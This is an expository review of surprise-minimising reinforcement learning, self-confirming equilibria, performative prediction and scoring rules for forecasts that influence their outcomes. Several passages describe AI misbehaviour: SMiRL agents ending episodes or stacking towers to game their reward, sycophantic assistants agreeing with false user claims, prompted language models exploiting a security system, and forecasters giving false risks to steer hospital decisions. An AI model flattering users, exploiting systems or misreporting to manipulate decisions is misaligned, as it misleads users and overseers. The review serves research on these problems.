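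A designer can add an explicit reward to the target, but the framework doesn't require one. The agent can also learn the target's parameters from data, but the model class stays fixed. The agent ends up favouring inputs that some model in the class can predict well, as far as its surroundings allow.

A narrow model class can lead an agent to prefer a narrow niche. Suppose the agent's class contains only constant temperatures, with a random scatter of 1 degree. Outdoors it is 20 degrees by day and 10 by night, with the same scatter. The best constant is 15, which is 5 degrees from both the day and night averages and leaves a divergence of 12.5 per reading (in natural logarithms). In a cellar at a steady 12 degrees, the divergence can fall to zero, so the agent favours the cellar however long it has studied the weather. If its class included daily cycles, it could predict both places equally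 well and would have no reason to avoid the outdoors.

The agent could also insulate the outdoor space until its temperature stopped changing. In the formula, moving to a predictable place and making a place predictable both count as changing $x$, but the difference matters considerably to anyone else who lives there. A richer model class removes this particular reason to insulate, so it is also a candidate safeguard.

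Hafner and colleagues note that their approach differs from active inference in a way that affects how narrow the niche becomes. Suppose an agent's model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to being in each of three rooms. An agent that matches this distribution divides its time between the rooms in those proportions, while an agent that maximises the probability of its inputs stays in the first room permanently. The maximising agent has an average surprise of 1 bit, compared with 1.49 bits for the matching agent, but its divergence from the model is 1 bit instead of zero. Active inference would converge on the single most probable input once the agent had nothing left to learn. Hafner and colleagues doubt that this would ever happen in a complex environment, because the agent would always have something left to explore.

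### Training agents to prefer familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents on a simpler objective from the same family. SMiRL, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, rewards an agent for being in states like those it has already been in. At each step, the algorithm

1. takes an action and observes the new state $s_t$;
2. pays a reward of $\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$, the log probability of that state under a model fitted to the states seen so far in the episode;
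3. adds the new state to the record and refits the model.

The policy takes the model's current parameters as input, so it can learn to anticipate how its actions will change the model and therefore its later rewards.

In the team's version of Tetris, pieces of three squares fall onto a board 4 cells wide and 10 high. The model records how often a block has occupied each cell. If a cell has been full in 1 of the last 20 states, leaving it empty contributes $\ln 0.95$, or −0.05, to the reward, whereas filling it contributes $\ln 0.05$, or −3.0. If the cell then stays full for 20 more states, the model's estimated chance of finding it full rises to 21 in 40, and the penalty for a full cell shrinks to −0.64. The reward therefore gives the agent a reason to prevent surprising states, but those states become less surprising as the model records more of them.

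The game keeps adding blocks, so keeping the board familiar means clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training without any reward from the game, SMiRL played almost perfectly, matching an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. Agents that sought novelty got worse as training went on, because they kept building new patterns instead of clearing rows. In other tests, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, and simulated humanoids learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff.

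Berseth and colleagues expected these results only in *unstable* environments, where surprising things happen whatever the agent does. They estimated the entropy of the states in Tetris at 17.1 under random play and 5.2 under SMiRL. In the Atari game Berzerk, the figures were 180.0 and 177.1, so SMiRL had little disorder to remove.

Useful play also depended on the researchers blocking easier ways to avoid surprise. In Doom, agents learned to end each episode as soon as possible because the next one would begin in a familiar state, so the researchers made the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents piled the pieces into a single tower, which quickly ended the game with very little variety in the board. The researchers changed the rules so that a lost game reset the board while the episode and its record of states continued, and agents then learned to clear rows. As in the cost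 formula, the agents' behaviour depended on which way of avoiding surprise was easiest.

An agent can also reduce surprise by moving somewhere more predictable. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent from the start, but it can escape through doors to a room they cannot enter. The doors are in different places each time, so looking for them means accepting more surprise at first. An agent trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the room. With an added bonus for visiting new locations, the agent learned to search for the doors, and its surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower later. This fits the argument that an agent minimising long-run surprise should explore, though here it needed a separate reward to explore enough.

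#### Starting with a desired board

In all these experiments, the model keeps updating, so the SMiRL agent does not impose a fixed model on the world. One variant comes closer. Before play began, the researchers added a board they had chosen to the record, a box pattern in one case and a checkerboard in another. The agent then arranged the falling pieces to resemble that board. The researchers did not reward it for making a checkerboard. Its model already included checkerboards when play began, and it acted to make the game match. The researchers showed example boards but did not report a success rate.

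Even this model slowly changes. If the record starts with 10 copies of the desired board, those copies make up only a tenth of it after 90 more states. An agent that can't produce the pattern will gradually come to expect whatever it does produce. Starting with more copies makes the original expectation last longer, as higher starting counts do in the grid simulation. In a walking task, the team seeded the record with eight recordings of 256 steps each. A simulated humanoid trained with this seeded record learned faster and fell less often than one that had only the walking reward and ordinary SMiRL.

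Berseth and colleagues contrast their method, SMiRL, with active inference systems that hold a "global prior" fixed and push the agent's states towards it. Those systems come closer to having a model that can be made to fit only by changing the world. SMiRL agents never choose between revising the model and acting, because the model is refitted automatically after every step and training shapes only the actions. Their success shows that reducing surprise can lead an agent to control its surroundings, but not that it would choose this over learning.

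#### Later tests of SMiRL

In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) ran SMiRL on two 10 × 10 grids, with 15 training runs on each. On one grid, butterflies moved at random. The SMiRL agent caught an average of 2.71 per episode, only modestly more than the 2.29 caught by an agent moving at random. The other grid was a maze in which nothing moved, and there the agent's success rate at finding the exit peaked at 1% during training. This is the dark room problem again, because SMiRL has no fixed preference that would drive the agent out.

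Their alternative, PRIME, rewards the agent for learning how its surroundings work and penalises noise that it cannot learn to predict. The PRIME agent caught 3.47 butterflies per episode and, at its best, reached the maze exit 79% of the time. That rate fell to 4% by the end of training. The researchers had predicted this fall, because an agent rewarded for learning has no reason to keep visiting an exit it already knows. An older novelty-seeking method, random network distillation, caught 3.26 butterflies per episode and peaked at 100% in the maze, so the results on these two grids do not show that PRIME is needed. Two other methods, S-Adapt and Mixture of Surprises, switch between seeking surprise and avoiding it. S-Adapt chooses which to do for each episode, while Mixture of Surprises follows a fixed schedule within the episode.

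#### When the surroundings are people

Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, applied SMiRL to a program that sets hourly electricity prices for office workers. The program was rewarded mainly for lowering the energy bill. The researchers added the SMiRL reward with a weight of 0.12, so the program was also rewarded when people's electricity use was similar from one day to the next. They tested it on simulated workers.

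With the extra reward, the program reached its best performance after about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000, and the workers' energy use became steadier. At a weight of 0.01, the extra reward made no noticeable difference, and at 0.25 or more, the program settled on worse prices than it would have found without it. Arnold and colleagues suspect that too much emphasis on avoiding surprise discouraged exploration.

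The program got its steady pattern by pushing consumption into the hours just before the expensive period. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the electricity grid on a large scale, and say they arose because the simulation left out a cost. This omission has the same effect as leaving the bystanders' burden out of $a$. The program's reward also left out the workers' convenience, so a more regular working day raised its score whether or not the new routine suited them. The simulated workers only responded to prices, so the experiment shows a change in their behaviour but not in their preferences.

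## Wrong models that survive on evidence the agent itself produces

The fast learner in the grid simulation never found its own shortcut because it avoided squares it believed were closed. It gained nothing from believing this, so a wrong model can last without any motive to protect it. The agent's beliefs determine what it does, its actions determine what it observes, and the observations agree with its beliefs.

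*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary tribe. Its members perform a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise fits their theory. Skipping the ritual once would refute it, but they don't try because they expect the sun would not rise.

### Beliefs that the agent never tests

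Game theorists call this situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*. As Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, each player does what is best given their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in actual play. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently. The definition also works for a single agent, with its surroundings in place of the other players.

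A seller with no costs can charge either 2 or 10. At a price of 2 she would sell 34 items a week on average and take in 68. At 10 she sells 2 items and takes in 20. She has always charged 10 and believes that a price of 2 would bring only 8 sales, worth 16. She therefore keeps charging 10 and sells 2 items a week, as she expects, while giving up 48 a week.

Her model class may be fine. Suppose it contains every straight line relating price to sales. That includes both the true line, $42 - 4x$ for a price of $x$, and her mistaken line, $9.5 - 0.75x$. Both predict 2 sales at a price of 10, so she can't tell them apart from her sales records, but she could after a few weeks at the lower price.

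### Beliefs that stay wrong despite testing

Misspecification can keep a belief wrong even if the agent tests it. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian learner whose model class excludes the truth ends up believing whichever model in the class has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin and a learner who considers only four probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The learner becomes certain of 0.6. If the only options are 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally badly, the learner forever swings between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

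The coin lands the same way whatever the learner does. When an agent's actions determine its data, the best-fitting model depends on those actions, and the actions depend on the model. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a point where the two agree. For a single agent that takes action $x$ with probability $\sigma(x)$, the misfit of model $\theta$ is

$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big[Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big],$$

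where $Q$ gives the true probabilities of each outcome and $Q_\theta$ gives the model's. The strategy $\sigma$ is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if it is optimal under some belief that gives all its weight to models with the smallest $K(\sigma,\theta)$. Actions that the agent never takes have a weight of zero in the sum, so the data place no limit on beliefs about them. If the model class contains the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming one.

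Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller with the same two prices and the same true sales. This seller considers only lines $a - bx$ with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5, which excludes the true values of 42 and 4. If she always charges 2, the line $40 - 3x$ fits her sales perfectly. That line also predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, which would bring in 100, so she raises the price. If she always charges 10, she sells only 2 items, and every line that fits this predicts at least 26 sales at a price of 2, so she lowers the price again.

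In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 weeks out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. The best-fitting line is then $a = 40$, $b = 10/3$. It predicts 33.3 sales at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, worth 66.7 either way, so she has no reason to prefer either price. She keeps trying both, but she never learns that the high price brings 2 sales instead of 6.7, because no line she considers fits the sales at both prices. Her average income is also 66.7, exactly as she predicts, so she could not detect the error from her total takings. The error costs her only 1.3 a week, far less than the untested belief cost the other seller.

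When its model is misspecified, an agent can also misread data that its own policy has sorted. Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. A student's two performances are actually independent, so a bad one tends to be followed by a better one whatever the instructor says, but her model doesn't allow for this. If she criticises everyone below average, those students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, while the students she praises get worse by the same amount. She concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. The smaller the penalty for criticising good work, the more of it she criticises.

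### *Epistemic Traps* and sycophantic assistants

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI systems. It uses a broader concept, from *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025), that also covers behaviour that never settles. An action is *rationalisable* if it belongs to a set of actions, each of which is optimal under some belief that best fits the data those actions generate. *Epistemic Traps* defines a system as safe if none of its rationalisable actions is unsafe.

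Their main example is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. An assistant can agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and the user then approves or disapproves. The true chance of approval is $p_S$ for agreeing and $p_H$ for correcting. The assistant's model has a single parameter $\theta$. It puts the chance of approval at $\theta$ for agreeing and $1-\theta$ for correcting, so it cannot represent a user who usually approves of both. If the assistant agrees a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, the best-fitting value is

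$$\theta^* = \alpha\, p_S + (1-\alpha)(1-p_H),$$

and agreeing looks better whenever $\theta^*$ is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. An assistant that always agrees estimates $\theta^* = 0.6$, infers that users would approve of only 40% of corrections, and keeps agreeing. One that always corrects estimates 0.1 and keeps correcting. Occasional experiments aren't enough to change the sycophantic assistant's policy. If it corrects users 10% of the time, $\theta^*$ is still 0.55, and the estimate falls below 0.5 only if it corrects them more than 20% of the time.

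If users approve of both responses less than half the time, the assistant keeps switching, because whichever response it has been giving looks worse than the alternative. Correcting is the only rationalisable response when $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$. Xu and colleagues conclude that users or the training process must reward sycophancy less than half the time, not just less often than honesty. They apply the same equations to hallucination, with a fluent falsehood in place of agreement.

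The threshold of 0.5 comes entirely from the assumption that the two approval rates add up to 1, and it disappears if each response has its own parameter. Xu and colleagues compare their assistant with one that knows both rates and therefore corrects users whenever $p_H > p_S$, so the comparison removes both the misspecification and the need to learn. A two-parameter assistant that had never corrected anyone could still wrongly believe that users dislike corrections, like the seller who never tried the lower price. And if users do approve of agreement more often, sycophancy gets more approval even under a perfectly accurate model.

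#### The experiments

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six language models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In one experiment, a simulated user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model either agreed or corrected the user. It then received a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1. The researchers varied the two reward probabilities over a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs of 50 rounds at each point. The models' weights did not change, so they could learn only from the last ten rounds, which were included in each prompt.

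The results followed the predicted pattern. In the last ten rounds, the median rate of agreement was near zero when correcting was usually rewarded and agreeing usually wasn't, and near 100% in the reverse case. Runs varied widely when both were usually rewarded, and the models switched answers most often when neither was.

But the experiment did not show that the models had the one-parameter belief. The researchers assumed, without measuring it, that earlier training had led the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement. A much simpler rule, which repeats an answer after a reward and switches after a failure, would also produce frequent switching when rewards are rare and long runs of one answer when they are common.

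In the other experiment, on deception, a model could either exploit a security system, gaining 100 if it escaped detection and losing 100 if it didn't, or report honestly for a sure 10. Exploiting does better on average than reporting honestly only if the risk of detection is below 45%. In the theory, an agent always exploits if it can't believe the risk is that high, and never does if it can't believe the risk is that low. The researchers wrote these limits into the prompts, telling the "overconfident" models that the risk was under 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". These models exploited the system nearly 100% of the time even when detection was certain. Models told that the risk was above 90% almost never did, even when there was no risk.

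This shows that the models followed instructions about what to believe despite contrary evidence in the prompt, but not whether ordinary training produces such limits. Xu and colleagues propose deliberately building the pessimistic kind into AI systems. Safety would then depend on a belief that evidence cannot correct.

### When exploration breaks the trap

Exploration works when the model class contains the truth and the agent has never tried the informative action. But an agent that is sure of its model sees no point in exploring. The agents studied by Halpern and colleagues plan ahead and value information, but only information that could decide between models they already consider possible. The tribe is certain of its theory, so it expects to lose by skipping the ritual for a day and to learn nothing from it.

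To allow for doubt, Halpern and colleagues give each action a probability of producing something the agent cannot explain, and assign a value to such a discovery. Suppose the ritual is worth 9 a day to the tribe, a day without it is worth 0, and each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Performing the ritual forever is then worth 90. If the members think that skipping it for a day has a 10% chance of revealing something new, and would otherwise resume it the next day, the discovery has to be worth more than 171, almost twice the value of performing the ritual forever, to justify skipping it.

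When none of the models an agent considers is true, exploration may only keep it switching between wrong ones. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between left and right, and each pays off half the time. The agent is sure that one of them pays off 75% of the time and the other 50%. After enough rounds of choosing right, it concludes that right is the 50% option and switches to left, where the same thing happens, so it goes back and forth forever.

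Here the agent needs a larger model class, such as a better set of lines for the seller who tries both prices. Bayesian updating will never provide one, because it cannot give any probability to a model outside the class it started with. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies populations in which a few agents adopt a larger class and models that lead to better payoffs spread. Errors about actions that agents actually take can disappear this way, since a larger class may explain the mismatch in the data. A self-confirming equilibrium survives every such change, because the old model already fits everything anyone has observed. The seller who never tries the low price therefore needs to experiment with it.

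A larger class of models does not guarantee an improvement either. Fudenberg and Lanzani found that, unless the larger class includes the truth, a model that fits the current data better can recommend a worse action. Variety in agents' preferences helps because it leads them to act differently and so produce evidence about more actions. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of behaviours that can persist, even among players who distrust their own models.

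### From selecting evidence to changing the world

In the single-agent examples so far, the agent's actions determine which evidence it sees but don't change what it would find if it acted differently. While the seller charges 10, it could still make 34 sales a week by charging 2. *Epistemic Traps* also assumes that users' approval rates stay fixed however long the assistant flatters them.

An action that changes the world can also reveal that the agent's model is wrong. In Halpern and colleagues' version of a story from colonial India, a governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting the snake population to fall from 1 to 0 on a three-point scale. Local people breed snakes for the money, some escape, and the population rises to 2. He cannot explain this with his model, so he revises it and withdraws the bounty.

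If the seller tries the low price of 2 in the first month, she sells 34 items a week and discovers her mistake. If she waits a year, the customers who wanted a bargain have settled on another shop, and the same price brings in only 8 sales. Her belief was false when she formed it, but her own pricing has made it true. This resembles performative prediction, in which using a forecast changes the outcome, although she never announced a forecast.

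The experiment that would once have shown her model was wrong now supports it. Her records show 2 sales a week at a price of 10 throughout, so they don't reveal the change. To detect it, someone would need a test from before the customers left, or data from a similar shop that had kept its prices low.

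## Predictions that change what they predict

The seller who always charged 10 took many months to change her market, but a forecast that people act on can change its own outcome much faster. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, so many drivers follow a forecast of the fastest route that the route becomes congested.

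Perdomo and colleagues call predictions that change what they predict *performative*. The examples that a model learns from then come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the model in use, rather than from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

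$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the model's error on an example $Z$. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data would return the same model:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

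Suppose that when a model forecasts a concert will sell out with probability $p$, the actual probability becomes $0.3+0.5p$, because people hurry to buy tickets for popular shows. Each time the developer retrains the model, its new forecast is the frequency of sellouts that the previous forecast produced. Starting from 0.3, the forecasts rise to 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625, and eventually settle at 0.6, where forecast and frequency agree.

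The *Brier loss* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is $f$, the expected loss is

$$(p-f)^2+f(1-f).$$

The left-hand term is the forecast's error, and the right-hand term is the randomness of the event. At the stable forecast of 0.6, the error is zero and the loss is 0.24. A forecast of 1.0 makes a sell-out 80% likely, so its loss is $0.04+0.16=0.20$. Substituting $f=0.3+0.5p$ simplifies the loss to $0.3-0.1p$, which falls as the forecast rises, so the best-scoring forecast is 1.0, even though it is wrong by 20 percentage points. It scores well because it makes the event more certain, just as swapping a bent coin for a two-headed one lowered average surprise while making the model less accurate.

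Retraining does not lead to 1.0, because each round treats the latest data as given. A learner would reach 1.0 only if its training somehow gave weight to how its forecasts affect the event.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For the concert, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition holds, and each round halves the forecast's distance from the stable point of 0.6. They also proved a limit on the distance between stable and optimal models. In this example the limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, so a stable forecast can still be very different from the optimal one.

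Retraining may never settle if people respond more abruptly. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and 20% die. Retraining then lowers the prediction to 20%, the unit withholds the care, and 90% die. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%. At that forecast the unit withholds the care and the Brier loss is 0.13, compared with above 0.41 for any forecast high enough to trigger the care.

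*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a looser kind of stability is possible however the data change in response to the model. An algorithm that updates as data arrive will reach it if its *regret*, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for ways to reach stability while deploying few models, since deploying a model often takes far more resources than collecting data.

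In this looser sense, a mixture of models can be stable, with the operator drawing one at random for each prediction. The intensive care unit could use a model that predicts a 70% risk of death for five patients in seven and one that predicts 71% for the other two. Only those two would get the extra care. The overall death rate would be 70%, so retraining on the pooled records would barely change the models. Yet giving everyone the care would cut the death rate to 20%. A stable model is one that has stopped changing, and the outcome can still be very bad.

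A model may also look accurate only because its developer tests it on people it has already influenced. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose developer generalizes from existing users to future ones. In the worst case, the existing users fulfil the app's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. The researchers find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, although retraining on the distorted sample can improve the guarantees on how well the model generalizes.

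### Why proper scoring rules reward wrong forecasts

A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Examples include the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which developers use in a different form to train language models. Honest reports are guaranteed the best expected score only if the forecast does not affect the outcome.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that without that assumption, every strictly proper rule has situations in which only one forecast would be accurate and a different one scores better. If the world's response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth responses, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and best-scoring.

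In the concert example, raising the forecast from 0.60 to 0.62 raises the chance of a sell-out to 0.61. The error adds only 0.0001 to the loss, while the event's randomness falls by 0.0021. Near an accurate forecast, the loss from error grows with the square of the exaggeration, but the benefit grows in proportion to it, so some exaggeration nearly always improves the expected score. If $G(p)$ is the expected score of an accurate forecast $p$, the reward for moving away from it is $G'(p)f'(p)$ per unit. This is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if $G$ is flat there, as it is for the Brier score at 0.5.

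The size of the exaggeration depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalises a confident mistake without limit, so the best forecast for the concert drops from 1.0 to about 0.82, which makes a sell-out 71% likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 from the true probabilities, and in a quarter of the runs the distance was above 0.138. The simulation shows how large the errors can be when forecasts have influence, but not how often real forecasts have that much influence.

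Accuracy is not enough to choose a forecast when several would come true. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. On the response curve they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. Retraining brings the forecast to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above 60%. The Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so a fairly safe bank and a probable run score equally well. The lowest loss, 0.054, comes from forecasting a run with certainty, which makes a run 94.6% likely.

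In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon found a similar problem with election polls. A pollster can always find a forecast that will still be correct after voters react to it, without changing who wins. But there may also be a forecast that comes true because it leads voters to elect the candidate who would otherwise have lost.

For events with only two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the error as small as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. These rules are impractical because the same mistake affects the score far more at some probabilities than at others. With the influence in the concert example and a tolerance of 0.01, a mistake near a probability of 2/3 would affect the score about 360 times as much as the same mistake near 1/2. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple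 class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a model that adds audits. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a machine built to make accurate predictions ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* classifies the dangers in the story and looks for examples of each in practice.

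One danger is a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as stocks rising because the machine predicted they would. This corresponds to a stable forecast like the 0.6 for the concert. Another danger is a pull towards whatever is easy to predict. A character in the story thinks of Orwell's image of tyranny and reflects that "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome". This second danger corresponds to the forecast of 1.0.

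The two dangers arise under different conditions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a reply to the story, argues that a predictor can approach a self-fulfilling prophecy without knowing that it is predicting its own effects. For instance, it might predict a world that contains an earlier version of itself, and each repetition would bring it closer to a fixed point. But this process leads to 0.6, not 1.0. Forecasts are pulled towards certainty only if something selects them by how well they score after people have reacted to them.

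The story also describes the opposite incentive, which it calls a market for entropy. In a betting market, a trader can bet on something unlikely and then make it happen. Traders can also profit by misleading each other. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an apparently fake poll put the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70. One expert thought the hoaxers mainly wanted to troll the press, but anyone who bought that bet after the price fell would have made money.

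### Option prices, elections and surnames

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguishes between a model that people merely use, one that changes their behaviour, and one that makes the world resemble it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) applies his scheme to machine learning and argues that deployed systems at least change behaviour. Showing that a predictor makes the world more predictable requires more than showing that it changes behaviour.

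Option pricing is the closest example. An option is a right to buy or sell an asset at a set price by a given date. MacKenzie recounts in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published their mathematical theory of option prices in 1973, the year the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argue that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, and because traders used it to find and exploit mispriced options, which pushed prices towards the theory. They reject the explanation that it had discovered an existing pattern. Brisset, who summarises their argument, places this success between 1973 and 1987.

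After the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% on 19 October 1987, option prices departed from the model in a lasting pattern known as the volatility skew. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the crash as their main example of how using a model can make it less accurate. Traders who used the model to limit their risks had to buy and sell the underlying shares or related contracts. In falling markets they had to sell more, which disrupted the price movements that the model assumed.

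It is also disputed how much the model changed the market even before 1987. In *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, Mixon (2009) finds that the boom in option trading did not change every aspect of pricing. He credits the boom mainly to the exchange and says the model refined what traders were already doing. The case is still good evidence that a model can make a market behave more like the model for a time. But traders adopted the model to make money, and nothing was adjusting it to make prices easier to predict.

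Election forecasts have clear influence, but there is little evidence that they make elections more predictable. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) describe a game they ran with 1,171 people. Players on two teams could pay $1 to vote for their own side, and won or lost $2 depending on the result. Before deciding, they saw each team's projected vote share and chance of winning. Voting fell by 3.4% when one side's chance of winning was 20 points above even, and by 6.9% when it was 40 points above. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

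If both sides' supporters stay at home equally often, turnout falls but the result is no easier to predict. If the favourite's supporters stay at home more, the race gets closer and harder to predict. Westwood and colleagues suspect that something like this hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, though they found no difference between the sides in their game. A commenter under *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021) suggests that polls matter more in primaries with many similar candidates than in general elections between two parties.

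An error in one forecast can also spread to others. On election night in 2018, a flaw in the live forecast on the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Republican odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50% soon afterwards.

Permanent surnames are an example of people deliberately making the world easier to predict. In many cultures, a person's name changed over their life and depended on who was speaking to them. States wanted to know whom they could tax or conscript, so they promoted permanent surnames, often against local resistance. A register with room for one fixed name per person is a misspecified model of such a place. Officials could have kept more complicated registers, but they changed the names instead. This changed the world to fit a model, but it was a policy with an openly administrative purpose, not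 the result of a published forecast or of a forecaster exploiting a scoring rule.

### Asking what would happen under each action

In the summer of 2014, one forecast suggested there might be 1.4 million cases of Ebola by early 2015 without further intervention. The forecast helped trigger an international response, and the actual number was far lower. That gap would be a bad error in a plain prediction, but it is much harder to fault a forecast that assumed no further intervention.

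*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) generalises this idea. If a forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take, the probability of the outcome *given* each action does not depend on the forecast. The intensive care unit can ask for the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it, and the forecasts of 20% and 90% stay correct whatever the unit decides.

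The forecaster can now influence which action the unit takes. If it reports both risks correctly, the patients get the care, and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If it falsely reports a 95% risk with the care, the unit withholds the care, and the expected loss on the forecast of 90% without the care is only 0.09. The false forecast is never tested, because no patient gets the care. The hospital's records would make the forecaster look perfectly accurate, much as the first seller's records matched her mistaken belief about low prices.

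Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is only one forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues proved a related impossibility result for more general ways forecasts might influence actions.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much better it does than the others. If the decision-maker takes action $a$, forecaster $i$ receives

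$$S_i=s(p_{i,a},q_a)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(p_{j,a},q_a),$$

where $s$ is an ordinary proper score, $p_{i,a}$ is its forecast for that action, $q_a$ is the true distribution of outcomes, and $n$ is the number of forecasters. The scores always add up to zero. Steering the decision towards a more predictable action no longer helps, because it raises everyone's accuracy equally.

In one version, the decision-maker takes the most favourable forecast for each action and then chooses the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters falsely say that patients who get the extra care have a 95% risk of death. The unit withholds the care and both score zero. If one switches to the honest figure of 20%, the unit provides the care, and the honest forecaster outscores its rival by 0.56. The forecasters therefore can't keep lying together if each tries to maximise its own score. Exaggerating the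 benefits of a bad action fails too, because the decision-maker may take that action and a rival can outscore the liar by forecasting it honestly.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. He also proves that only zero-sum scores of this form can achieve this while treating all outcomes alike. The method also works for long lists of actions, because the decision-maker can repeatedly split the list in half, which would take about 20 comparisons for a million actions.

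The experiments used a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson deliberately let training take account of how each forecast changed the decision. Without the zero-sum score, the model became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same point. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising.

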